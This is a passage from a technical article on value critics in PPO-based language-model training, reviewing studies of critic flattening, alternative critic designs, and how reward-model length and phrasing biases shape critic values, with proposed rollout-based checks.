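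For example, suppose two neighbouring prefixes have representations (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), the critic predicts 0.5 for both, and the response succeeds. The gradients are (−1, −0.1) and (−1, 0.1), which add up to (−2, 0), so the update raises both values by the same amount.

The critic can learn the difference only from other responses in which the two kinds of prefix lead to different outcomes. Even then it learns slowly, because the feature that distinguishes the prefixes is small. With plain gradient descent, the critic in this example would learn the common level 100 times as fast as the difference. Adam, the optimizer that Li and colleagues used, adjusts the step size for each weight and would narrow this gap. Real representations have thousands of dimensions, so 100 is not an estimate for a real critic, but the example shows how values can stay flat for a long time even though the exact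 values would give a lower loss.

### Training on three positions

To weaken both effects, Li and colleagues applied the critic's loss at only a few well-separated positions. Their method, SP3O (sparse proximal policy optimization), applies it 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, and also at 95% for responses of at least 6,144 tokens. The labels and the policy's loss stay the same, and the critic still predicts a value at every token.

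The squared error of SP3O's critic was 36% lower than that of ordinary PPO's critic at 30% of the response, 11% lower at 60% and 21% lower at 90%. Li and colleagues subtracted each response's mean before measuring the error, so the gain concerns variation within responses. But SP3O trains its critic at these same three positions, so the figures don't show how accurate the values are between them. Each critic was also scored against reference values from its own policy, and one policy's values may be easier to predict than the other's.

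The policies' average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems also rose, from 37.6% with PPO to 45.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller model still reached 44.7% with 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as the main positions, but only 36.6%, slightly below PPO, with three randomly placed positions.

The result for random positions is a problem for both explanations. Apart from the weight given to long responses, the loss at three random positions and its gradient are the same on average as when all positions are used. Random placement therefore has the same variance penalty as ordinary training, with more noise. Three random positions are also usually far apart, and the average gap between them is a quarter of the response. If the benefit came from skipping near neighbours, random placement should have produced much of it.

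Something about the fixed positions must matter. They leave out the opening of the response, where a single outcome is usually the noisiest label, and Li and colleagues found that covering later positions generally helped. Without the extra position at 95%, accuracy fell by 1.5 points and the rate of repetitive output rose from 1% to 18%, so part of the gain may come from preventing a failure near the end of long responses. Training at three, four or eight positions worked better than dense training, while using 16 or 64 lost most of the benefit. Li and colleagues report considerable variation between runs in that comparison, so differences of a point or two mean little.

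### A critic that adds up changes

Wang and colleagues tested whether critics at least get the direction of a change in value right. They divided responses from an 8-billion-parameter model at nine positions, estimated the value at each from 128 continuations, and checked whether the critic's value moved in the same direction as the estimate. PPO's critic was right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last.

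Flattening alone would give a figure near 50%, because tiny random movements agree with the true direction half the time. A lower figure suggests the critic had also learned a systematic error. However, the set of intervals changed during training, because Wang and colleagues excluded those where the two estimates were equal. This left 68% of PPO's intervals at the first checkpoint and 49% at the last.

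Their alternative, Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO), relies on the rule for how a token changes the odds of success. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Once the policy has written token $y_t$, the chances of success and failure are

$$V^\pi(s_{t+1}) = \frac{V^\pi(s_t)\,P_\pi(y_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P_\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad 1 - V^\pi(s_{t+1}) = \frac{\big(1 - V^\pi(s_t)\big)\,P_\pi(y_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}{P_\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

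Dividing one by the other cancels the common denominator. Taking logarithms then turns the multiplication of odds into addition:

$$\log\frac{V^\pi(s_{t+1})}{1 - V^\pi(s_{t+1})} = \log\frac{V^\pi(s_t)}{1 - V^\pi(s_t)} + \log\frac{P_\pi(y_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P_\pi(y_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}$$

Suppose the current value is 0.5, so the odds are 1 to 1 and the log-odds are 0. The policy then generates a token that is three times as likely in successful continuations as in failed ones. The log-odds rise by log 3, or about 1.10. The odds become 3 to 1, and the new value is 0.75. If the value had been 0.9, the same token would have raised the odds from 9 to 27 and the value to only 0.964.

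An ordinary critic computes each value separately, so it can produce a jump only if two almost identical prefixes give very different outputs. TPPO's critic outputs a change in log-odds at each token, adds up all the outputs so far, and converts the sum into a probability. After a false claim, one strongly negative output would be enough, because all later values inherit it. The label is still the final outcome, but the loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the critic gave to the actual outcome. Its gradient with respect to the output at position $i$ is

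$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=i}^{T}(v_t - R)$$

Each output's gradient sums the errors of every value that depends on that output, so outputs at different positions get different gradients even though they share a label. The new design affects which sequences of values are easy to learn, but its additive rule doesn't guarantee correct changes, since any sequence of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 can be produced by adding up changes in log-odds.

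To isolate this effect, Wang and colleagues kept the policy fixed and trained three critics on its responses. The ordinary critic got the direction of change right 50.5% of the time when trained with squared error and 50.7% when trained with cross-entropy. TPPO's critic reached 52.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 53.8%. For changes larger than one standard error of the estimate, the cumulative design raised accuracy from 51.1% to 53.9%. The improvement is probably real, but the critic still gets the direction wrong almost half the time.

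The critic's learned outputs help explain why the gain was so small. In one reported set of statistics, the change in log-odds per token had a mean of −0.0005 and a standard deviation of 0.002. Even 100 tokens in a row at two standard deviations below the mean would lower a value of 0.5 only to just under 0.4. By contrast, the false claim about an equation removed almost all of the estimated chance of success. Outputs this small can move the value gradually towards the right answer over a long response, but they cannot change it sharply at a mistake.

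### Whether better credit explains TPPO's gains

The policies improved far more than the critic did. Average accuracy on seven sets of math problems was 7.0 points higher than with PPO for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points higher for the 8-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to better credit assignment, citing their finding that the signs of the advantages became 15 to 20 points more accurate after the first checkpoint.

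That measure is a poor test of how well a critic assigns credit. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the outcome minus the prediction, so any critic whose predictions lie strictly between 0 and 1, as TPPO's do, gives every correct response positive advantages and every incorrect one negative advantages. The reference advantage has the same sign unless all 128 continuations from a prefix had the same outcome as the response. In that case it is exactly 0, and the comparison counts the critic as wrong. A higher score can therefore mean only that this happened at fewer prefixes.

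The published counts support this explanation. They include the share of intervals in which the estimated value changed at all, which is low when many outcomes are already settled:

| Training step | TPPO's gain in advantage sign accuracy (points) | TPPO's lead in share of intervals with a change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 15.3 | 13.8 |
| 300 | 16.6 | 14.8 |
| 400 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
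| 500 | 19.4 | 18.9 |

The two columns are almost equal, so most of the apparent gain in credit assignment seems to reflect a difference between the policies. PPO's critic outputs are unbounded, so predictions above 1 or below 0 could account for some of the rest.

Theory also gives a reason to doubt the explanation. The main experiments used $\lambda = 1$, where a critic's errors add noise to the policy's updates but don't change their average direction. Li and colleagues point out, however, that errors still matter in a finite batch, and that PPO's limits on each update can turn noise into a systematic effect.

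If a critic helps by reducing noise, it should help less in larger batches, which already average out noise. Wei and colleagues found this pattern in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. On mathematics problems, PPO outperformed group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the critic with a comparison between responses to the same prompt, at small batch sizes. GRPO caught up at 256 to 1,024 responses per update, depending on how heavily PPO relied on its critic. A critic's benefit at one batch size is therefore weak evidence that it assigns credit to tokens more accurately.

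TPPO's measured gain also depends on the strength of the PPO baseline. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and tested on seven similarly named sets of problems. The untrained model scored 23.6% in one paper and 23.1% in the other, so the evaluations seem comparable. Ordinary PPO reached 48.5% in Li and colleagues' experiments but only 37.5% in Wang and colleagues', where TPPO reached 45.9%. The training problems differed, but TPPO's 8.4-point gain over PPO is smaller than the 11-point gap between the two PPO runs. The papers also share six authors, so they are not fully independent evidence about flattening.

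Wang and colleagues also tested the cross-entropy loss and the cumulative design separately, which gives some evidence about the cause. An ordinary critic with cross-entropy improved on PPO but stayed behind TPPO, while TPPO's cumulative design with squared error deteriorated early in training. The design therefore helps only with a suitable loss. TPPO also stayed ahead when the policy used $\lambda = 0$, with advantages computed over segments of the response. Each segment's advantage then comes directly from the change in the critic's predicted value, so this result is better evidence than the main one that the critic assigns useful credit.

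TPPO's log-odds require an outcome that is either success or failure, so they don't apply to reward-model scores. Wang and colleagues leave non-binary rewards to future work. A critic for preferences could instead add up changes in the expected score, since without a KL penalty a prefix's value equals the prompt's value plus the advantages of the prefix's tokens.

### Critics that classify

*Start Classifying* (2026) keeps separate predictions for each prefix, but its critic outputs a probability for each of 101 value ranges between −0.1 and 1.1 instead of a single number. The critic is trained with cross-entropy to match a narrow bell curve that covers two or three ranges around the observed return. PPO uses the mean of the predicted distribution as the value.

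The paper compared this critic with an ordinary one on 7,680 prefixes of solutions to competition problems, using 256 continuations of each prefix to estimate its actual success rate. The new critic's Brier score, a squared error for predicted probabilities, was 19.4% lower. Its average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 18.4% lower, and its largest gap was 27.9% lower. The ordinary critic overrated prefixes that were likely to fail and underrated those likely to succeed, so its values were too close together. Even with the new critic, the average gap was 0.21, which is large for a quantity between 0 and 1.

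Although the classifying critic was better calibrated, it separated correct from incorrect responses less well, as measured by its average predictions. We can work these out from the average advantages the paper reports. The ordinary critic predicted 0.77 on average for correct responses and 0.60 for incorrect ones, while the classifying critic predicted 0.54 and 0.47. The improvement in calibration may have come mostly from lowering predictions that were too high.

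*Start Classifying* emphasizes that the new critic's positive and negative advantages are about equal in size. A critic that always predicted 0.5 would produce the same balance, and an exact critic would do so only if half the responses succeeded.

The paper's control experiments are informative about the cause of the ordinary critic's errors. At $\lambda = 1$ the return is always 0 or 1, so only two different labels ever occur, however many ranges the critic has. All the versions below learn from the same information:

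| Critic's label | Average accuracy of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| One number, squared error | 15.9% |
| Two classes, success or failure | 15.5% |
| The single nearest of 101 ranges | 14.9% |
| The two nearest ranges | 17.6% |
| A bell curve over neighbouring ranges | 18.7% |

The labels contain the same information in each case, so these results suggest a difference in optimization, unless they are largely due to chance. Widening the curve by a third also lowered the best accuracy from 18.7% to 17.0%. *Start Classifying* accepts that squared error is valid in principle and attributes its problems to optimization and calibration. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with a fixed policy, changing only the loss barely affected the direction of value changes, so a classifying loss may correct the general level of a critic's values without fixing the flattening.

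*EasyPPO* (2026) attributes the problem to noise in finite batches. Prompts whose returns vary a lot can dominate the critic's updates, so it divides each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its returns. It also trains the critic on responses that hit the length limit and uses somewhat smaller critic batches. It reports better results than both PPO and the classifying critic, improving on PPO by a relative 14.9% on programming tasks with graded rewards but only 2.3% on competition mathematics. Preference scores are also graded, and their spread can differ between prompts, so this weighting could matter more for human preferences than for mathematics. However, the weighting only changes how much each prompt counts and adds no information about which part of a response deserves credit.

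### Critics that reason before they predict

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that the cause is instead the network itself. An ordinary critic computes a value in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Theorists have constructed decision problems whose values require long sequential calculations, and under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a network of fixed depth cannot carry them out. Making the network larger wouldn't remove this limit, but letting it write out intermediate steps would.

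Their critic is a language model that reads the problem and the partial solution, reasons in text, and then rates the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. Its prompt also includes the policy's size and recent success rate. The critic learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 minus the squared difference between its prediction and the observed outcome. This is the same objective and label that an ordinary critic uses.

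Shan and colleagues compared the two types on about 14,000 prefixes from a fixed policy, with 16 continuations each. They also tested whether each critic could pick the best of several possible next segments:

| Test | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | – |
| Best of two segments | 60.4% | 71.1% | 50% |
| Best of four segments | 38.8% | 49.2% | 25% |
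| Best of eight segments | 20.4% | 33.2% | 12.5% |

The advantage in squared error was larger on unfamiliar problems, at 39% to 53%. General ability was not enough, since GPT-5, prompted to make the same predictions without training, had an error of 0.129, about twice that of the ordinary critic. The extra facts about the policy lowered the trained reasoning critic's error only slightly, from 0.058 to 0.051.

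These results are strong evidence that the training objective isn't what makes ordinary critics inaccurate, because a different network did better with the same squared error and the same kind of label. They are weaker evidence for the theory about depth. Ordinary critics from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters had similar errors, as the theory predicts, but the errors also varied sharply with the random seed. If the network couldn't represent better values, the errors should have been similar across seeds, so the variation suggests that ordinary critics can represent better values than training usually finds. The theorems also concern specially constructed problems, and nobody has shown that the values of ordinary mathematics solutions are that hard to compute.

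The reasoning critic predicts one value for each segment of about 120 tokens, rather than one for each token. If a 4,000-token response starts with an even chance of success and the uncertainty resolves evenly over its length, the exact value typically changes by about 0.09 per segment, just under one step on the critic's scale. Each training iteration also takes 2.1 times as much computation as a PPO iteration.

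The policy trained with this critic averaged 51.9% accuracy on six problem sets, compared with 50.4% for PPO with an ordinary pretrained critic. Two more runs of the ordinary version reached 51.2% and 50.9%, so the lead over its three-run average is about one point. Shan and colleagues report only one run of their own method. Their critic improved much more than TPPO's, but their policy improved much less, so a policy's gain is a poor guide to how accurate its critic has become.

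A reasoning critic would have a harder task with human preferences than with mathematics, where it can look for mistakes and estimate whether the policy will recover from them. For preferences, it would have to predict the score that a particular reward model will give to text the policy has not yet written, accounting for any quirks in its scoring. Shan and colleagues tested only problems with checkable answers.

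## Testing for the influence of length, position and phrasing

A critic trained on preference scores has to predict the reward model's biases along with its sound judgments. If the reward model scores long answers higher, prefixes that lead to long answers have higher returns, and an accurate critic must give those prefixes higher values. A developer who sees a critic give wordy text higher values therefore can't tell from the critic alone whether the bias comes from the critic or the reward model.

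Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 to the score for every 50 tokens in the finished answer. The policy usually finishes at 300 tokens from one prefix and at 500 from another that makes the same points in a chattier style. The correct values of the two prefixes then differ by 0.4, even though their substance is the same. Between two finished answers, a gap of 0.4 would mean a 60% chance that an annotator prefers the longer one. More training would only make the critic reproduce the gap more exactly, so the developer has to fix the reward model.

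Now suppose the reward model ignores length, but the critic still puts the chatty prefix 0.4 higher. Continuations from the two prefixes then earn the same average score, and the error belongs to the critic. The rollout reference separates the two cases:

| Gap in the rollout reference | Gap in the critic's values | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | The reward model favours length and the critic predicts this correctly |
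| 0 | 0.4 | The critic has a length preference of its own |
| 0.4 | 0 | The reward model favours length and the critic has missed it |
| 0 | 0 | Neither favours length |

A gap in the reference shows what the reward model scores higher, but the higher score isn't necessarily a mistake. Longer answers can be more informative, so people still have to judge whether the extra length improved the answer.

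A KL penalty in the reward also changes the gap between the two prefixes' correct values. If the penalty averages 0.002 per token, it exactly cancels this reward model's length bonus, and the gap is zero when the prefixes are equally long.

### Why a length bonus should not make values climb

It is tempting to look for length bias by checking whether the critic's values rise as a response gets longer. But a bonus for the finished length doesn't make exact values rise on average. With a bonus of $c$ per token and no KL penalty,

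$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{score without the bonus} \mid s_t] + c\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[T \mid s_t]$$

The last term contains the expected final length, not the length so far. An exact critic's estimate already includes the tokens the policy is likely to write, so this term changes only when the text makes a longer or shorter ending more likely.

A plot of average value against position can still rise even if the critic makes no mistakes. Suppose half of the answers stop at 100 tokens and half at 300, the two groups can't be told apart by their first 100 tokens, and the score is just the bonus of 0.002 per token. The exact value is then 0.4 up to token 100, and 0.6 afterwards for the answers that continue. Only those answers remain in the plot after token 100, so the average rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

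The effect of a length penalty on the critic's values depends on when training applies it. If training subtracts the whole penalty from the final score, each value includes the penalty for the expected total length. If training subtracts a share at each token, each value includes only the penalty still to come, so values tend to rise along the response, as they do with a KL penalty. The advantages are the same in both versions, because the penalty already applied is the same for every possible next token.

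### How much reward models favour length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) argued early on that response length drives much of what RLHF achieves. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three preference datasets. Only WebGPT, a set of long-form answers to questions, had human labels. The Stack Exchange preferences came from upvotes, and a language model generated the preferred and rejected replies in RLCD, a dialogue dataset.

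| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Correlation between reward-model score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of PPO over the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

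Singhal and colleagues calculated the third row by sorting answers into 20-token length ranges and comparing rewards before and after PPO within each range. The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. The share was 15% with a stronger KL penalty, which kept lengths closer together. The win rates come from language models used in place of human annotators, and these models may also favour long answers.

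A correlation of 0.72 between length and score means that length alone accounts for about half of the variance in scores. A critic could therefore reach an explained variance of around 0.5 near the end of a response using only the response's length.

Removing the reward model's preference for longer answers was hard. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one, the correlation between length and reward fell to −0.13, but the model's accuracy also dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing. On the RLCD data, the same balancing left the correlation at 0.62.

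### Newer reward models can penalize length

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them recent, on answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a verbose rewrite of the correct answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the rewrites 477. A reward model without a length bias should score the original correct answer and its rewrite above the incorrect answer equally often.

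All five models failed this test, but their biases differed in direction. The oldest was close to chance when the two answers had similar lengths, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. Someone testing a critic therefore can't assume in advance whether it will favor longer or shorter answers.

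Simple correlations would have hidden the penalty for padding. One of the newer models that penalized padding had a positive correlation of 0.267 between score and length on RewardBench 2, a mixed benchmark. Longer answers in a mixed collection are often better, so a model can penalize padding and still tend to give longer answers higher scores, whereas the matched pairs hold the content roughly fixed.

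Phrasing strongly affected the same models' scores. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. All the models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Scores also correlated with how typical a response was of a particular language model. These correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairings.

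### Corrections that work on average and fail within prompts

*CoLD* (2025), a paper on length bias in models that grade steps of mathematical solutions, lists several corrections for ordinary reward models. The simplest is a penalty proportional to length. Another estimates the average score of responses of similar length and subtracts it.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested a correction of the second kind on five reward models. Across all responses to AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. It did much worse among responses to the same prompt, where the four newer models all ended up with negative correlations, three of them stronger than before the correction.

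The arbitrary level of scores for each prompt can produce this result. For example, programming questions might get answers of about 400 tokens with scores near 3, and factual questions answers of about 50 tokens with scores near 1, while length makes no difference within either group. A correction fitted to all the answers would subtract 2 points per 350 tokens. It would remove the overall correlation but introduce a penalty for length within each prompt. On the same benchmark, Fein and colleagues found an average within-prompt correlation of only 0.10 before any correction, so much of the 0.316 correlation probably came from differences between prompts.

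Their own correction works inside the reward model. They average its internal representation of verbose answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the difference to a direction $p$ of length 1. Each new representation $h$ then loses its component along that direction before the model computes a score:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This lowered the average within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.10 to 0.04. On mathematics problems it fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy in choosing among 64 answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method didn't work for flattery, because removing the direction for agreement with the user also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

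Correcting a bias can also push the policy towards another fault. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, which has no critic, and subtracted a length penalty of up to 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left both at their starting levels. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough to rule out a shift of this kind.

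They also prove that a fixed test set can't show whether a correction will work. They construct four cases with identical test-set results. The correction succeeds in the first, succeeds but strengthens another bias in the second, replaces one bias with another in the third, and overshoots in the fourth. The cases differ only in the policy at the start of training. This is a reason to measure length effects in a critic on the current policy's own continuations, as a rollout reference does. Correcting the reward also changes the correct values immediately, while the critic still reflects the old reward until it has retrained.

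### A critic that made responses shorter

Yuan and colleagues found that responses changed length even though the reward did not obviously favor shorter or longer ones. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, without a KL penalty. A rule-based check assigned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for an incorrect one, ignoring the reasoning before it. With ordinary PPO, responses became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy fell as they shortened.

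The critic started as a copy of a reward model that gave lower scores to fragments that ended earlier, so the critic's values rose with position. Yuan and colleagues also found that earlier tokens had more positive advantages. This pattern is good evidence of critic error even without a rollout reference, because an exact critic's advantages average zero at every position.

Yuan and colleagues explain the shrinking by saying that the policy came to favour early tokens. A small calculation makes the link to length clearer. Suppose the correct value is 0.5 everywhere, so it makes no difference when the policy stops. The critic starts at 0.2 and climbs steadily to 0.5 by token 600. Near the start, the average advantages of stopping and of continuing to token 600 are:

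| Next token | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| End the response | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Continue | 0.01 | 0.30 |

Stopping brings the real reward of 0.5 immediately, which is 0.3 more than the critic predicted. At $\lambda = 0.95$, continuing earns credit mainly for the tiny rise in the critic's values over the next few dozen tokens. PPO would therefore favour stopping early even if doing so lowered the average reward by as much as 0.28. At $\lambda = 1$, both choices get the actual outcome minus the same prediction, so the bias disappears.

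The same error would do less damage in a short response. If the values climbed from 0.2 to 0.5 over a 48-token summary, continuing would have an advantage of about 0.12 instead of 0.01. This may help explain how Stiennon and colleagues could start from a copied reward model and use $\lambda = 0.95$.

In the mathematics experiments, the shrinking stopped when Yuan and colleagues trained the critic beforehand, with the same reward and length limit. The reward did depend on length indirectly, because a response that reaches the limit never gives an answer, but that dependence alone doesn't seem to explain the shrinking.

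### Training the critic before the policy

Their method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), begins with value pretraining. They freeze the policy, sample responses from it, and train the critic on the observed returns with $\lambda = 1$. They start training the policy only once the critic's loss is low. The loss first drops quickly, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the critic learning the right range of outputs. It then falls slowly, as the critic learns which tokens are better than others.

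The slow phase seems to matter. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect overfitting at 150 steps, although a single comparison on a small exam can't establish that.

VC-PPO also keeps the critic's lambda at 1 while lowering the policy's. Yuan and colleagues report that the whole method raised the AIME score from 5.6% to 49.0%, but they tested ordinary PPO with a limit of 8,000 tokens and VC-PPO with 16,000. At 8,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 41.9%, still far above PPO's 5.6%, and GRPO scored 35.8%.

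*VAPO* builds on VC-PPO and removes the components one at a time. Its scores are for a different training setup, so the columns can't be compared with each other:

| AIME accuracy | VC-PPO, 8,000 tokens | VAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6% | 5% |
| Without value pretraining | – | 11% |
| Without separate lambdas | 29.4% | 33% |
| Without a length-dependent lambda | – | 45% |
| Full method | 41.9% | 60% |

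The row on separate lambdas appears to describe two different experiments. Yuan and colleagues also report the AIME score of 29.4% for a policy lambda of 1, which suggests that both lambdas were 1 in that run. If so, their comparison tests the policy's lambda, with scores of about 41% to 42% at 0.95 and 0.99, and 34.3% at 0.9. *VAPO* attributes its drop in score to the decay of the reward signal, so its critic presumably used a lambda below 1. Together, the two results support a high lambda for the critic and a slightly lower one for the policy.

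### A lambda that depends on length

*VAPO* sets $\alpha$ to 0.05 in its formula for the policy's lambda, $1 - 1/(\alpha\ell)$. This gives 0.8 for a response of 100 tokens, 0.95 for 400 and 0.9975 for 8,000. Whatever the response's length, each advantage depends mostly on changes in the critic's value over the next 5% of the response. The final score's direct weight in the first token's advantage is about $e^{-20}$, or two billionths, so the advantages of early tokens still depend almost entirely on the critic.

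This rule can't correct a critic whose values rise with position. In the 600-token example, the advantage of continuing would be about 0.015, compared with 0.30 for stopping. The ablations are consistent with this, since VAPO without value pretraining scored 11% even with the length-dependent lambda.

The rule is also not clearly a good default. In a later comparison on AIME problems, *EasyPPO* reports a best score of 64.1% for PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and 30 steps of critic pretraining, and 54.9% for VAPO. This suggests that much of PPO's apparent weakness came from combining an untrained critic with a low $\lambda$. However, the comparison used a different model, left out one of VAPO's additional losses and ran each method only once.

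Developers can also build the critic without copying a reward model. *JustRL II* (Pan, Zhou and Li, 2026) starts the critic from the policy's weights and sets its initial output level to the average pass rate of the training problems. A tester would still have to check for a slope, because this sets only the initial level.

### Long responses count for more in the critic's loss

A critic can pick up a length effect from its loss as well as from its starting weights. Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both give PPO critic losses that average over all tokens in a batch, so a 300-token response has three times the weight of a 100-token one. This can bias a critic that gives nearly the same value throughout a response, but not one that can give every prefix its own value, because each response passes through a given prefix only once.

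Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time, and that correct solutions take 100 tokens and incorrect ones 300. The value of the prompt is 0.5. A critic that can output only one number for the problem minimizes its loss at 100/400 = 0.25, because three quarters of the tokens come from incorrect solutions. If the reward model favours length, the critic's estimate is too high. In the earlier example with scores of 0.2 for 100 tokens and 0.6 for 300, the critic minimizes its loss at 0.5, although the average score is 0.4.

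SP3O, Li and colleagues' method of training the critic at three or four positions per response, removes most of this imbalance. Its variant with three random positions also removes most of it but did no better than PPO, so the imbalance probably wasn't the main problem in their experiments.

### Responses that reach the length limit

Developers limit the length of responses during training, and responses that reach the limit are cut off before they finish. The share of responses cut off can grow as responses get longer. In a run without a critic, the MiniCPM RL Team saw it rise from about 1% to between 6% and 8% as the average length grew from about 30,000 tokens to nearly 50,000. Developers often leave these unfinished responses out of the policy's update because their rewards are for incomplete work. *EasyPPO* examines the effect of also leaving them out of the critic's training.

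The critic then learns the average return among responses that finish:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s_t, \text{finished}] \quad\text{instead of}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s_t]$$

Suppose 60% of continuations from a prefix finish, with an average reward of 0.8, and the other 40% hit the length limit and get 0. The correct value is 0.48, but the filtered critic learns 0.8. The error grows as a response nears the limit because fewer continuations finish, which lowers the correct value but not necessarily the filtered critic's.

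This removes the policy's incentive to finish, because a finished answer with a reward of 0.8 has an advantage of 0 under the filtered critic, instead of the 0.32 it would have under the correct value. *EasyPPO* proves a similar result for whole responses. With an exact critic, filtering both networks makes the policy maximize its reward among finished responses, no matter how few there are. The proof doesn't fully carry over to individual tokens.

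The predicted failure appeared in experiments that trained a 9-billion-parameter model on programming problems, with graded rewards and a limit of 32,768 tokens. When filtering applied to both the policy and the critic, the reward of finished responses rose while the share of unfinished ones approached 100%. Without any filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Filtering only the policy's update and training the critic on all responses worked best of the three, and *EasyPPO* adopts this rule.

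The rule isn't enough by itself. The same run still had a burst of unfinished responses near step 160. On mathematics problems, PPO's best score was 60.7% with this rule and 64.1% without filtering. The complete EasyPPO method, which also rebalances the critic's updates, reached 65.5%.

When rewards come from human preferences, someone has to choose a score for responses cut off at the length limit, because a reward model's output for a fragment means little. That score becomes part of the correct value. Rollouts used to check the critic must therefore apply the training limit to the prefix and continuation combined, and give responses that reach it the same score as in training. If the tester lets continuations run longer than training did, an accurate critic will seem too pessimistic late in the response.

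### Checks on position, length and phrasing

Testing for the influence of position needs no extra continuations, because every response that reaches token 100 is already a continuation of its own first 100 tokens. The tester takes responses that the critic hasn't trained on, subtracts the critic's value at token 100 from each observed return, and averages the differences to get the critic's average error at that position. With 10,000 responses and returns that have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is at most about 0.01 for an accurate critic. Repeating this at other positions shows whether the error changes with position. The tester must include every response that reaches the position, even those that end right after it, because selecting responses by what happens later would bias the average.

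An average can hide errors that cancel, such as values that climb too fast in long answers and too slowly in short ones. To find these, the tester needs a rollout reference at two or more positions in each response and compares the slopes:

$$\text{excess slope} = \frac{\big[V(s_b) - V(s_a)\big] - \big[\hat V_K(s_b) - \hat V_K(s_a)\big]}{b - a}$$

If a critic is exact, the difference between its value and the reference averages zero in any group of responses, even a group selected by final length, because the reference is computed from newly sampled continuations.

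The test for length uses pairs of prefixes from the same prompt that make the same points in fewer or more words, like the concise and verbose answers of Fein and colleagues. The tester compares the critic's gap between the two prefixes with the reference's gap and interprets the result using the table of four cases. With 200 pairs, 16 continuations per prefix (6,400 in total) and scores with a standard deviation of 1, noise in the reference gives the average gap a standard error of 0.025. That is small enough to easily detect a critic whose average gap is wrong by 0.1.

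The tester can also compare prefixes with equal numbers of tokens to see whether the critic can still identify the better one when length so far gives no clue. The finished answers may still differ in length, so the tester should record the length of the continuations too. If one prefix leads to answers 200 tokens longer, the reward model's length bias can still affect both the reference and the critic.

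The pairs for testing phrasing differ only in wording, such as "The answer is Canberra" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra". If the hedge lowers both the critic's value and the reference by 0.5, the reward model penalizes hedging. If the reference drops by only 0.1, the critic exaggerates the penalty by 0.4. The reference is necessary even when an automatic check scores the answer, because after a hedge the policy may check its work and correct a mistake.

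If another language model writes the paraphrases, the reward model's scores may reflect the paraphrasing model's style rather than the intended change. The critic may also never have trained on such text, and errors on prefixes that the policy never writes have little effect on training. It is better to sample many of the policy's responses to each prompt and find hedged and direct versions among them.

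Researchers have run parts of this programme, but on reward models or on critics for mathematics:

| Check | Reward models trained on preferences | Critics trained on automatic checks | Critics trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values or advantages against position | Not applicable | Yuan and colleagues | None found |
| Change along a response compared with rollouts | Not applicable | Li and colleagues, Wang and colleagues | None found |
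| Concise and verbose pairs | Fein and colleagues | None found | None found |
| Hedged and direct pairs | Fein and colleagues | None found | None found |

It makes sense to run the position check first on a preference-trained critic, before the policy's first update. The check uses responses that training generates anyway, and a critic copied from a reward model is most likely to fail it then.

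## Testing whether token-level credit matches what people valued

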